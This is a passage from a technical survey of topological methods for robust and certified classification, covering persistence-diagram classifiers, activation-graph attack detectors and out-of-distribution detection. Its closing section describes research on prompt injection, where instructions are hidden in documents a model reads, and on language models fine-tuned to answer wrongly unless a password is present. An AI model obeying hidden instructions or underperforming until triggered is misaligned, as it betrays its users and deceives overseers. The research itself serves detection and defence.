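An ℓ∞-distance neuron computes u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the sup-norm distance from the input x to a vector w plus an offset b, instead of the weighted sum used by an ordinary neuron. Training adjusts w and b. By the triangle inequality, changing each coordinate of x by at most δ changes u(x) by at most δ. This holds for every neuron in a layer, so the layer has Lipschitz constant 1 in the sup-norm, and so does any stack of such layers.

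The diagram with points (0, 6), (3, 7) and (4, 5) has the stable rank (3, 2, 0.5). A neuron with w = (1, 2, 1) and b = 0 outputs the largest of |3 − 1|, |2 − 2| and |0.5 − 1|, which is 2. If every entry of the stable rank rises by 0.1, the output rises to 2.1. The output of an ordinary neuron with weights of 1 would rise from 5.5 to 5.8.

Standard training techniques can increase the Lipschitz constant. Batch normalisation, for instance, divides each feature by its standard deviation, which stretches distances whenever the standard deviation is below 1. The Stable Rank Network therefore only subtracts the mean. It has five layers, with 1,200, 700, 300, 80 and 5 neurons.

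Agerberg and colleagues build the learnable function F, which rescales births and deaths, as the integral of a mixture of Gaussian curves, so its Lipschitz constant is the mixture's maximum value. In their experiment, leaving births and deaths unchanged worked about as well. They report results for that simpler version, whose Lipschitz constant from diagram to scores is K = 1. Computing the certified radius then takes one run of the network, one subtraction and a division by 2.

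### Results on ORBIT5K

ORBIT5K is a benchmark of 5,000 point clouds in the unit square, each with 1,000 points. Each cloud is the path of a point that starts at random and moves by the rule

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a\,y_n(1-y_n) \bmod 1, \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + a\,x_{n+1}(1-x_{n+1}) \bmod 1.$$

The dataset has 1,000 clouds for each of five values of a (2.5, 3.5, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3), and the classifier has to predict which value produced a given cloud. Some values leave large holes in the square, so H1 is informative.

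Agerberg and colleagues compared their Stable Rank Network with their own version of PersLay, the learned layer that does not force points on the diagonal to contribute zero. Both classifiers used only H1 diagrams from the alpha filtration. On unaltered diagrams, the Stable Rank Network was 79.6 percent accurate and PersLay 84.4 percent. Published results for four kernel methods on this benchmark range from 72.4 to 85.9 percent, and the original PersLay reached 87.7 percent. The constraint therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, but the network stays within the range of published results.

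PersLay has no useful Lipschitz constant here, so Agerberg and colleagues attacked it instead. They adapted an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed for images in 2017. It looks for an altered diagram D′ that minimises

$$W_\infty(D,D') - \lambda\,\mathcal L(D'),$$

where 𝓛 is the classifier's error on D′ and λ sets how much error counts against distance. The search starts from D with a fixed number of extra points close to the diagonal. It then moves all the points along the gradient, and puts back any point that leaves the region where death is at least birth.

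| Bottleneck radius | Stable Rank Network, certified (at least) | PersLay, under attack (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.6% | 84.4% |
| 0.00001 | 79.6% | 27.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.8% | 27.4% |
| 0.1 | 74.6% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 51.3% | 24.8% |

The certified figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy and the attack figures are upper bounds, so the Stable Rank Network is more robust than this PersLay to changes in the diagram at every nonzero radius in the table. At radius 1, the Stable Rank Network's true robust accuracy is between 51.3 and 79.6 percent.

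PersLay loses 57 percentage points of accuracy at radius 0.00001 but only another 2.6 by radius 1, which is 100,000 times as large. This fits Agerberg and colleagues' suspicion that extra points near the diagonal cause the loss. If they are right, the weakness is specific to this design rather than general to learned vectorisations. A version of PersLay in which points on the diagonal contribute nothing, and whose Lipschitz constant is controlled, might do much better, but the experiment did not include one.

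### Is a radius of 1 large?

The average bottleneck distance between two diagrams of the same class ranges from 0.9 to 5.0, depending on the class. For diagrams of different classes, it ranges from 2.7 to 19.4, depending on the pair of classes.

These distances limit the robustness radius that any classifier can achieve. Suppose two diagrams with different labels are δ apart. Moving each point halfway along the best matching gives a diagram at distance δ/2 from both. A classifier can give this diagram only one label, so its robustness radius cannot exceed δ/2 at both original diagrams. For a typical pair from the closest two classes, this limit is about 1.4, so a radius of 1 is a large part of what is possible. Some pairs must be closer than average, and their limit is lower. For the farthest two classes, the limit is about 9.7, so a radius of 1 is modest.

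The certified radius looks much smaller when expressed as movement of the points. Agerberg and colleagues multiplied all births and deaths by 1,000 to make the distances easier to report, so a radius of 1 means 0.001 in the units of the filtration. If those units are ball radii, the Hausdorff bound applies directly, and the certificate covers any change that moves every point by less than 0.001, a thousandth of the width of the square. For 1,000 points scattered at random in the square, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.016, or 16 times as much.

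Some software stores squared radii. GUDHI's *Alpha complex* documentation gives the filtration values as "alpha square values". scikit-tda's *Source code for cechmate.filtrations.alpha* takes square roots at the end, so cechmate returns unsquared radii. Agerberg and colleagues define the scale as a ball radius but do not name the software they used to build their alpha diagrams.

With squared radii the translation changes. Moving every point by up to δ still changes each birth and death radius by at most δ. If no loop in either cloud dies at a radius above R, then

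$$|d'^2-d^2| = |d'-d|\,(d'+d) \le 2R\delta,$$

and the same bound holds for births and for points that match the diagonal. The certificate then covers displacements below 0.001/(2R). For R = 0.1 this is 0.005, five times the displacement for plain radii. So the result in the table could mean either, and anyone repeating the experiment should check before quoting a displacement.

In both cases, the certificate does not cover even one outlier. Moving one point into the middle of a hole of radius 0.1 gives a Hausdorff distance of about 0.1, far outside the certified range.

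### Edited diagrams and real point clouds

The attack on PersLay changes births and deaths directly, so the result may not be the diagram of any actual point cloud. For example, under the alpha filtration, any loop formed by three points in the plane is born at half the longest side of their triangle and dies at the radius of the circle through all three points, which is at most 1.155 times as large. The attacker can move the loop's death to twice its birth, even though no three points have such a diagram.

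Extra points near the diagonal have a similar problem. On its own, a triangle produces a loop only if all its angles are less than 90 degrees, and a very short-lived loop comes from a triangle whose largest angle is just below 90 degrees. Someone editing the diagram can add a point anywhere near the diagonal, but an attacker who can move the data only slightly can create such a loop only where a triangle is already almost right-angled.

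The Stable Rank Network's certificate covers every diagram within the radius, including ones that no point cloud could produce, so it covers every change to the points that moves the diagram by less than the radius. PersLay's accuracy of 27.4 percent is an upper bound only for attackers who can edit diagrams, and its accuracy against attackers who move points could be much higher. The experiment therefore doesn't show which classifier is more robust to changes in the point cloud. To find out, one would have to attack PersLay by following the gradient back through the diagram to the coordinates of the points.

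### Certifying agreement with the ideal rule

Majhi and colleagues also certify a classifier of diagrams, but their certificate covers the risk of an unlucky training sample instead of a changed input. Their classifier turns each diagram into a vector by summing responses to landmarks. It then applies the nearest-centroid rule, which averages the training vectors of each class and gives a new diagram the class whose average is closest. With unlimited training data, the averages would be the true class means, and the rule would be the ideal nearest-centroid rule. The certificate concerns whether the trained rule agrees with this ideal one.

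Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, every class average lies within η of its true mean. Then the distance from a vector z to each average differs by at most η from its distance to the corresponding true mean, so the difference between z's distances to two classes changes by at most 2η. With the same probability, the two rules therefore agree wherever the ideal rule's closest mean is nearer than any other by more than 2η. The argument has the same form as the one for M/2K, except that the centroids move instead of the input.

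Majhi and colleagues say that the certificate "fires" when

$$\eta < \frac{\Delta}{2}, \qquad \eta = \max_c\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c)\log(2k/\alpha)}{m_c}},$$

where Δ is the smallest distance between two class means, k is the number of classes, m_c is the number of training diagrams in class c, and tr(Σ_c) is the average squared distance of that class's vectors from their mean. They describe every prediction as certified once this holds. Their theorem gives less, because it leaves out a band around each boundary between classes. The condition only ensures that the class means themselves lie outside the bands. Many test inputs may still lie inside.

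In tests on 12 benchmarks with α = 0.05, the certificate reportedly fired on eight. On six of these, it fired in at least 99 percent of 50 training splits. On the other two, both social-network datasets, it fired in six and two splits.

| Benchmark | η (median) | Δ/2 | Splits in which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 0.35 | 0.78 | 100% |
| DHFR (756 molecules) | 0.038 | 0.047 | 99% |
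| IMDB-B (1,000 social networks) | 0.79 | 0.41 | 12% |
| REDDIT-5K (4,999 social networks) | 0.075 | 0.059 | 4% |
| ORBIT5K | 0.017 | 0.0024 | 0% |

On ORBIT5K, η is seven times too large for a certificate of agreement. About 50 times as many clouds should be enough, because η is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Majhi and colleagues' conclusion that no amount of data would help is therefore too strong for this kind of certificate. The certificate would be of little use, though, because the nearest-centroid rule is only 33.9 percent accurate on this dataset, compared with 20 percent for guessing and 87.2 percent for a linear classifier on vectors of the same kind.

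DHFR shows the same gap between agreement and accuracy. The certificate's condition is met in almost every split, yet the nearest-centroid rule is right only about 59.5 percent of the time with two classes. Guaranteeing correct answers also requires every diagram of a class to lie within Δ/2 − η of its class mean. Majhi and colleagues point out that training data can't establish this, since the sample may not contain the most extreme diagrams.

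The certificate also does not guarantee robustness to perturbations. If an attacker alters a diagram, the trained and ideal rules may agree on the altered version but both classify it differently from the original.

### A perturbation radius for landmark vectors

Bagchi, Majhi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings*, supply the missing radius for the same kind of vector. Let Φ(D) be the vector of a diagram with at most n points, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the response to a single point. A linear rule computes the score s(D) = β₀ + ⟨β, Φ(D)⟩ and compares it with a threshold t. Moving the diagram by ε changes the score by at most nL‖β‖ε, so the decision cannot change within the radius

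$$\frac{|s(D)-t|}{nL\|\beta\|}.$$

There is no factor of 2 because the threshold doesn't move. With several classes, s(D) − t becomes the difference between the scores of the predicted class and a competing class, and β becomes the difference between their weight vectors. The certified radius is then the smallest radius over all competing classes.

The factor n reduces the certified radius. Majhi and colleagues use n = 50 in their experiments, and their rescaled vectors have L = 1. With ‖β‖ = 1, a score 1.2 above the threshold gives a radius of 0.024. The Stable Rank Network has no such factor, but its scores are in different units, so one can't compare the two methods from their formulas alone.

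For the nearest-centroid rule, Bagchi and colleagues combine both kinds of error. Let M_c′ be how much closer the vector is to the nearest average than to the average of another class c′, and let η_c and η_c′ be the error bounds for these two averages. The ideal rule gives the same label to every diagram within

$$\frac{1}{2nL}\min_{c'}\,\big(M_{c'}-\eta_c-\eta_{c'}\big),$$

provided this number is positive and the error bounds hold. Suppose a vector lies 1 from its own class average and 2 from the only other one, and both averages have an error of at most 0.2. With n = 50 and L = 1, the radius is 0.6/100 = 0.006. This test applies to one input at a time, so unlike the earlier certificate it detects inputs that are too close to a boundary.

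Both formulas assume diagrams with at most n points. Majhi and colleagues enforce this by keeping the 50 most persistent points, but that step can invalidate the certificate. Suppose we keep only one point from a diagram containing (0, 2) and (10, 11.99). We keep the first because it has slightly more persistence. If its death falls to 1.98, we keep the second instead, so the shortened diagram moves by 1 although the full diagram has moved by only 0.02. Bagchi and colleagues warn that selection by persistence can be discontinuous near ties and must be controlled separately. Stable ranks avoid the problem because truncating sorted lists of persistences never increases the sup-norm distance between them.

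| Certificate | What may change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Agerberg and colleagues | the diagram | the correct label |
| Majhi and colleagues | the training sample | agreement with the ideal rule, outside a band |
| Bagchi and colleagues, linear rule | the diagram | the trained rule's label |
| Bagchi and colleagues, nearest centroid | the training sample and the diagram | the ideal rule's label |

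Bagchi and colleagues did not test these radii on a classification benchmark, so there is no certified accuracy to compare with the Stable Rank Network's 51.3 percent. The linear classifier that gets 87.2 percent on ORBIT5K would be an obvious one to test first, once the selection of points is under control.

### Images and text

For greyscale images, the Stable Rank Network's chain is already complete in theory. The sup-norm theorem gives K₁ = 1 when the change to an image is measured by the largest change to any pixel, so a margin above 0.063 would certify a prediction against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The same margin would also certify it against changes of Euclidean length up to 8/255, because the Euclidean length is never smaller than the largest change to one pixel.

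Such a margin is hard to get. By the halfway argument, two images with different labels can both have a radius of 8/255 only if their diagrams are at least 0.063 apart. The diagrams of a bright ring and a bright bar are easily that far apart because the ring has a high-contrast hole, but a 6 and the same image turned upside down, which reads as a 9, have identical diagrams. A filtration that records position could distinguish them, but many of these first convert the image to black and white. That step has no Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change can push a pixel across the threshold.

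The linear rule needs a larger margin. With n = 50 and L = 1, its score must be at least 1.57‖β‖ from the threshold to certify changes of 8/255. Faint noise can also produce hundreds of short-lived components, which are candidates for the 50 places. Majhi and colleagues' certificate would apply to images without a stability theorem, since it only needs independent training examples and well-separated class means. However, it would still not limit what an attacker can do.

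Text has no pixel values or distances, so computing a diagram from it requires choosing a map from words to points. Suppose each word has a fixed vector, and an attacker may replace any number of words with others whose vectors lie within δ. No distance between two points changes by more than 2δ, so the Vietoris–Rips diagram moves by at most 2δ. The Stable Rank Network's answer is then safe if its margin exceeds 4δ. This would be a guarantee against synonym swaps, but the classifier would be weak because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words and so have the same diagram. Inserting one word whose vector is far from all the others could also move the diagram a long way.

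Vectors from a language model would reflect word order. But changing one word could then move every point in the cloud, and bounding those movements would require a Lipschitz constant for the language model.

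## Computing diagrams from a network's response to one input

The certified classifiers above take only a persistence diagram as input, but most networks take pixels or words directly. Researchers have tried computing a diagram from such a network's activity on one input, without changing the network, and checking whether the diagram looks unusual. An unusual diagram may indicate an adversarial example or an input unlike the training data.

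### From activations to a diagram

The diagram comes from the induced graph, which some papers call the activation graph. Its vertices are the network's neurons, including the inputs and outputs. If neuron u has activation h_u(x) on the input x, and the connection from u to v has weight W_vu, then the edge between u and v has weight

$$\phi_x(u,v) = |W_{vu}\,h_u(x)|.$$

This is the size of the signal that u sends to v. Because of the absolute value, a signal that strongly suppresses v counts as much as one that strongly excites it. The usual procedure has six steps:

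1. Run the network on the input and store all the activations.
2. Compute the weight of every edge.
3. Keep only some of the edges, since a single layer can have millions.
4. Add these edges from heaviest to lightest, letting each neuron enter with its heaviest edge.
5. Record the scales at which components appear and merge, which gives the H0 diagram.
6. Compare the diagram with those of clean inputs. This often uses a kernel, a similarity score that a support vector machine can work with.

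Software usually negates the weights so that births come before deaths. The examples here use the weights themselves, so each birth value is larger than its death value.

An example network has inputs a and b, hidden neurons c and d, and outputs e and f. The hidden neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. On the input (1, 0.5), the outputs are e = 3.52 and f = 2.8, so the answer is e. Changing each input by 0.1, to (0.9, 0.6), gives e = 2.69 and f = 3.36, which changes the answer to f.

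| Edge | Connection weight | Edge weight at (1, 0.5) | Edge weight at (0.9, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c–e | 1.6 | 4 | 3.36 |
| a–c | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| b–d | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| d–f | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.52 |
| c–f | 0.4 | 1 | 0.84 |
| a–d | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| b–c | −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| d–e | −0.4 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

For the original input, c and e start a component at 4, and a joins it at 3. b and d start a second component at 2, and f joins it at 1.8. The edge c–f merges the two components at 1. The diagram therefore has the point (2, 1) and one component that starts at 4 and never dies. For the altered input, the point is (2.52, 0.84) and the component that never dies starts at 3.36. The bottleneck distance between the diagrams is 0.64.

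The other three edges only close loops. Connections run only between successive layers, so the graph has no triangles to fill a loop, and every loop lasts forever. Most of this work therefore uses only H0.

In a common variant, all the neurons are present from the start. Each merge then contributes a single number, here 4, 3, 2, 1.8 and 1. These are the edge weights of a maximum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the vertices without loops and has the largest total weight. *Non-negative Matrix Factorisation with Topological Regularisation* (2026) describes this correspondence as standard. Kruskal's algorithm finds such a tree the same way, by adding the heaviest edges first and skipping any that would close a loop.

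### Counting edges to detect attacks

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, tested the idea on MNIST with a small convolutional network that was 98.7 percent accurate. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to turn each of 50 digits into nine adversarial images, one for each wrong label, with an average Euclidean change of 1.83. A second set of 450 images had larger changes, averaging 3.54, which made the network more confident in its wrong answers.

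The network's largest layer has 25.7 million connections, so they kept only the heaviest 1 percent of edges in each layer. For detection, they looked at which neurons and edges were in the components with persistence above a threshold λ, rather than at distances between diagrams, because different parts of a network can produce the same diagram. Their most accurate detector just counted these edges and flagged an input if it had many more than clean digits usually do.

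| Adversarial images | λ | Accuracy | Clean images flagged (of 450) | Adversarial images missed (of 450) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smaller changes | 0.1 | 96.9% | 18 | 10 |
| smaller changes | 0.05 | 81.6% | 7 | 158 |
| smaller changes | 0.01 | 78.6% | 6 | 168 |
| larger changes | 0.1 | 98.4% | 14 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 98 percent is for the larger changes, which are easier to detect. The result also depends heavily on λ. Gebhart and Schrater compared values of λ on the test images, so their best figures are probably too optimistic. They wrote that they could not envision how an attacker with full knowledge of the method would defeat it, but they did not try to build such an attack.

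Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, used the same kind of graph to study how adversarial examples work. They tested whether a 7 altered to be read as a 1, for example, activates the parts of the network that real 1s activate. They took the edges that appeared in an altered image's persistent components but not in the original's, looked for them in clean images of the target class, and found no match. They concluded that an attack instead modifies the structure that the original image already activates, and that the effects change the answer in later layers.

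They also trained a support vector machine to predict an image's class from its persistent components. On adversarial images, all of which the network misclassified, this classifier recovered the original class 70 to 83 percent of the time on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Information about the original class therefore survives inside the network. This is weaker evidence for their explanation of attacks, because the attacks targeted the network's output. A separate classifier might also recover the class from the raw pixels, but they did not test one.

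### Connections that training did not strengthen

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, propose a more specific explanation. One can often delete most of a trained network's connections with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that clean inputs depend on only a few of them. Goibert and colleagues hypothesise that adversarial inputs also send signals through the rest, which they call under-optimised edges. They rank the connections in each layer by how much training increased their magnitude,

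$$|W_{vu}| - |W^{\text{init}}_{vu}|,$$

and keep the share q with the lowest values.

The name is slightly misleading because the measure also selects connections that training shrank. A connection that training shrank from 1 to almost 0 ranks below one that did not change.

Suppose every connection in the six-neuron network started with magnitude 1, and we keep half of each layer. The remaining edges are a–d, b–c, c–f and d–e, which form two separate components starting at 1 and 0.8. On the altered input they start at 0.84 and 0.72. The diagram now moves by 0.16 instead of 0.64, so the choice of edges can matter a great deal. (These weights are invented, so the smaller movement is not evidence against the hypothesis.)

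To test the hypothesis, Goibert and colleagues built a detector from the diagrams of under-optimised edges. They compared diagrams with a sliced-Wasserstein kernel, which projects the points onto many lines and matches them along each line. A support vector machine trained only on clean inputs then decided which diagrams looked unusual. They tested it in four settings:

| Data | Network | Share of edges kept | Layers used |
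|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet (small) | 2.5% | all |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 5% | all |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet (deeper) | 27.5% | last convolutional and linear |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet | 30% | last convolutional and linear |

The experiments used three attacks. PGD repeatedly changes the input along the gradient of the network's error, Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Boundary uses only the network's predicted classes. Two existing detectors served as baselines. Mahalanobis measures how far an input's activations are from the class averages, and LID estimates the local dimension of the data around those activations.

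The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The diagrams scored higher than both baselines against all three attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and about the same on CIFAR-10. For a PGD attack on SVHN that changed each pixel by at most 0.01, the AUC was 0.87 for the diagrams, 0.78 for LID and 0.71 for Mahalanobis. An AUC of 0.87 means the detector still ranks about one pair in eight the wrong way round.

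A simpler baseline gives the support vector machine the raw weights of the same edges, without computing a diagram. It was competitive with Mahalanobis and LID on the two LeNets, but not on the ResNets. The diagram therefore seems to help on larger networks. However, part of the gap could come from the choice of q, which Goibert and colleagues chose to suit the diagrams and reused for the raw weights, and part from the two methods' different kernels. On the two easiest datasets, counting the points in the diagram worked as well as the full method.

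The results were weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The diagrams still detected PGD attacks better than LID did, but neither method detected the other two attacks well. Goibert and colleagues also adjusted their settings for each attack on CIFAR-100, which defenders can do only if they know the attack in advance.

Two other experiments test the hypothesis more directly. On CIFAR-10, diagrams of under-optimised edges gave better detection than diagrams of well-optimised ones. This shows that the under-optimised edges carry useful information, but not that attacks depend on them. Deleting the edges is a better test of that dependence. When Goibert and colleagues pruned an MNIST network, accuracy under PGD seemed to be best with about 67 percent of the connections removed. They describe earlier research on pruning and robustness as inconclusive, and a result from one small network isn't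 enough to resolve the question.

Their theoretical argument for pruning uses the fact that, in a ReLU network, the derivative of an output with respect to an input is a sum over the active paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its connection weights. Pruning leaves fewer terms in the sum, which can make the derivative smaller. But the terms can have opposite signs, so removing some can also make the derivative larger.

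None of these experiments separates the shape of the graph from the overall strength of the signals. In a ReLU network without offsets, making an image 10 percent brighter multiplies every edge weight by 1.1, so the edges enter in the same order but the whole diagram expands. Neural persistence, a related measure that uses connection weights without activations, has a similar problem. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) cites work by Girrbach and others showing that the measure depends substantially on the variance of the weights. Comparing the diagrams with a detector that uses only the total signal strength would help separate the effect of shape from that of strength.

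*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of the network's response to each input but analyzes it with a graph neural network instead of persistent homology. On CIFAR-10, its detector was 97 to 99 percent accurate when trained and tested on the same attack, and 97 to 100 percent accurate when trained on attacks that use the network's gradients and tested on attacks that don't, or the reverse. But the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, almost ten times the common limit of 8/255. Extracting one graph took 16 to 21 seconds. The paper doesn't compare its method with persistence diagrams, so it remains unclear whether the diagram is the best summary of the graph.

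### Inputs unlike the training data

Activation graphs can also help with out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that do not come from the same source as the training data. Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, compute a separate maximum spanning tree for each pair of successive layers. Each tree has a fixed number N of edges, so they compare two trees by sorting their weights and taking the root mean square difference,

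$$\mathrm{Dist}(D,D') = \Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (w_i-w_i')^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For each class, they store the average of the training data's sorted lists at each layer. The topological uncertainty of a new input is the distance between its list and the predicted class's average, averaged over the layers.

They compared this with the usual baseline, which flags inputs on which the network has low confidence. The table gives the AUC in percent for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with a column added for the opposite rule of flagging inputs with high confidence.

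| Unfamiliar inputs | Low confidence | High confidence | Topological uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.9 | 45.1 | 86.4 |
| MNIST | 58.3 | 41.7 | 94.7 |
| SVHN | 27.6 | 72.4 | 65.8 |
| Textures | 32.6 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
| Uniform noise | 31.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.2 | 72.8 | 88.2 |

Topological uncertainty beats the standard rule every time, often by a wide margin. In the last four rows, the standard rule is worse than guessing because the network is more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Reversing the rule would beat topological uncertainty on SVHN and textures, but in practice one would not know in advance whether to reverse it, a problem that topological uncertainty avoids.

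In *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yeh and Yang (2025) extend the method to Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. For each input, they draw 30 sets of weights, compute the diagrams for each set, and score how much the diagrams vary. They then compare the scores for a batch of new inputs with those for a batch like the training data. To estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one, they repeatedly shuffle the scores between the two batches. They flag the new batch if this proportion, the p-value, is below 0.05.

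They trained small networks on SVHN, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and tested each on data from all three and from CIFAR-10. In their table, the p-value is below 0.05 in all nine cases where the network was not trained on the dataset being tested, and above 0.05 in the three cases where it was. The text describes CIFAR-10 as undetected by the SVHN network, although the table gives a p-value of 0.026. Fashion-MNIST nearly caused a false alarm on its own network, with a p-value of 0.053. The test applies only to whole batches, so it cannot identify individual bad inputs.

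Yeh and Yang prove a stability theorem for these scores. If two sources of inputs are close in Wasserstein distance, the distributions of their scores are also close, up to a constant that depends on the architecture, the weights and the size of the input domain. The theorem limits how much a small shift in the data can change the scores, but it does not guarantee detection, because two very different sources could still produce the same scores. The proof also treats the layers' Lipschitz constants as fixed, although they vary with the random weights. To be complete, it would need to average over the weights.

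### How far an activation diagram can move

We can derive a similar bound for the diagram of one input. Suppose the graph has the same edges for every input, including any whose weight happens to be zero. Let w_ℓ be the largest absolute connection weight on the edges leaving layer ℓ, and let Λ_ℓ be the Lipschitz constant, in the sup-norm, of the map from the input to that layer's activations. If the input changes from x to x′, the weight of an edge from neuron u in layer ℓ changes by at most

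$$|W_{vu}|\,|h_u(x)-h_u(x')| \le w_\ell\,\Lambda_\ell\,\|x-x'\|_\infty.$$

By the stability theorem for functions on a fixed complex, the diagram moves no farther than the largest change in any edge weight. Therefore

$$d_B(D(x),D(x')) \le \max_\ell\,(w_\ell\,\Lambda_\ell)\,\|x-x'\|_\infty.$$

Lacombe and colleagues prove a slightly looser version for each layer. They find the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in each earlier layer, and bound Λ_ℓ by the product of these sums. They replace w_ℓ with the corresponding sum for the next layer.

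In the six-neuron network, the weights into d have a total magnitude of 4.8, more than those into c, so Λ is 4.8 for the hidden layer. The largest weight leaving that layer is 1.6. The bound for a change of 0.1 is therefore 1.6 × 4.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.77, not much more than the actual movement of 0.64.

The bound quickly becomes useless in a deeper network. Suppose each neuron's incoming weights have a total magnitude of 5, for example 100 connections averaging 0.05, and no single weight is above 0.3. The bounds below are for a change of 8/255 to each pixel.

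| Layers before the edge | Bound on Λ | Bound on the diagram's movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 625 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 91,912 |

If no activation exceeds 10, then no edge weight exceeds 3, so the diagrams of two connected graphs can never be more than 3 apart. By the fourth layer, the bound already exceeds this trivial limit. Using only the last layers, as Goibert and colleagues do for ResNets, makes the graph smaller but keeps the edges with the worst bounds.

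Training the network so that each layer's total is close to 1 would keep the bound small at any depth. But it would also limit how fast the class scores can change, so the margin formula M/2K would certify the prediction without any diagram.

### When edges disappear

The bound requires a fixed graph, but implementations often drop edges with zero weight. ReLU produces many of these, because every edge leaving a neuron with zero activation has zero weight. Gebhart and Schrater drop them explicitly. Goibert and colleagues say they study the same edges for every input, but report that clean and adversarial inputs can have different numbers of components that never die. This number cannot change if the edges are fixed, so some edges must be disappearing from their graphs too.

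This can make the distance between two diagrams infinite. Suppose we keep only the edges a–c, c–e, d–e and b–d of the six-neuron network. At the input (0.3, 0.9), c has activation 0, so c–e disappears and the graph splits into two components that never merge. At (0.301, 0.9), c has activation 0.003, and c–e joins everything into one component. The first diagram has two infinite bars and the second has one, so every matching between them moves some point an infinite distance.

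Gebhart and Schrater avoid infinite distances by ending every surviving component at the lowest edge weight in the graph. The distance is then finite, but the diagram can still jump. In the example, the lowest weight falls from 0.9 to 0.005 when c–e appears, and the diagram moves by about 0.9 although the input changes by only 0.001. Keeping c–e in the graph with weight zero removes this jump, because the two components then merge at 0 for the first input and at 0.005 for the second.

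Gebhart and Schrater select the heaviest edges separately for each input, so the graph can also change between inputs when an edge near the cut-off drops out. Goibert and colleagues select edges using only the network's weights before and after training, so their method would satisfy the bound if it kept the zero-weight edges.

### Why detection and stability conflict

A certificate is stronger when the diagram changes less, but a detector works only if an attack changes it noticeably. Lacombe and colleagues say a low Lipschitz constant is "not crucial" for their method because they want to tell inputs apart.

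For a detector, a small constant can even help the attacker. Suppose a detector flags any input whose diagram is more than 0.5 from a reference diagram, and a clean input's diagram is 0.2 away. If the diagram moves by at most 3 times the change in the input, an attack that changes the input by less than 0.1 will not be flagged. Gebhart and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the size of most Carlini–Wagner perturbations and the distance the diagram moved, which suggests that smaller attacks are also harder to detect in practice.

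Ideally, the diagram would change little under harmless noise but a lot under an attack of the same size. Goibert and colleagues illustrate this with points on a circle, where random noise in every point barely changes the diagram but one badly placed adversarial point changes it a lot. The comparison is misleading because one distant outlier is a large change in Hausdorff distance. A Lipschitz bound depends only on the size of the change, so it cannot distinguish an attack from noise of the same size.

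Guaranteeing detection would require a positive lower bound on how far the diagram moves whenever a small change to the input alters the answer. No such bound holds for all networks. For example, if a network has two identical halves, swapping its inputs swaps its outputs. The inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) produce the same induced graph with the neurons relabelled, and so the same diagram if we keep all the edges. The network gives these inputs different answers, but a detector that uses only the diagram cannot tell them apart.

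## Comparing diagrams of many activations in language models

A persistence diagram can also describe a network's response to a collection of inputs. Each input's activations in one layer become a point, and the diagram records the shape of the cloud formed by thousands of these points. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) uses such diagrams to compare language models under normal conditions and under attack. The study first appeared as *Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses persistent homology to visualise how small adversarial changes to a text affect a model's activations.

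### From prompts to 41 numbers

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token. The last token's vector can depend on all the text before it, so researchers often use it to represent the whole prompt. In Mistral 7B, one of the models in the study, this vector has 4,096 entries.

Fay and colleagues studied two kinds of attack. In the first, prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document that the model reads while carrying out a user's request. The data for this attack came from *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), whose test set has 31,134 clean prompts and 31,134 poisoned ones, which contain a hidden instruction. Fay and colleagues used activations from six models: Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Phi-3-medium (14 billion) and Llama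 3 70B.

The other attack was backdoor fine-tuning. Fay and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer test questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. They then compared the models' activations without the password (the locked state) and with it (the unlocked state).

For each model, layer and attack, the analysis has six steps:

1. Draw 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations from the normal condition and 64 from the adversarial one.
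2. Compute the H0 and H1 Vietoris–Rips diagrams of each subsample.
3. Take the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of five quantities: H0 deaths, and the births, deaths, persistences and birth-to-death ratios of H1 points. This gives 35 numbers.
4. Add the number of bars, total persistence and persistent entropy for H0 and for H1, which makes 41.
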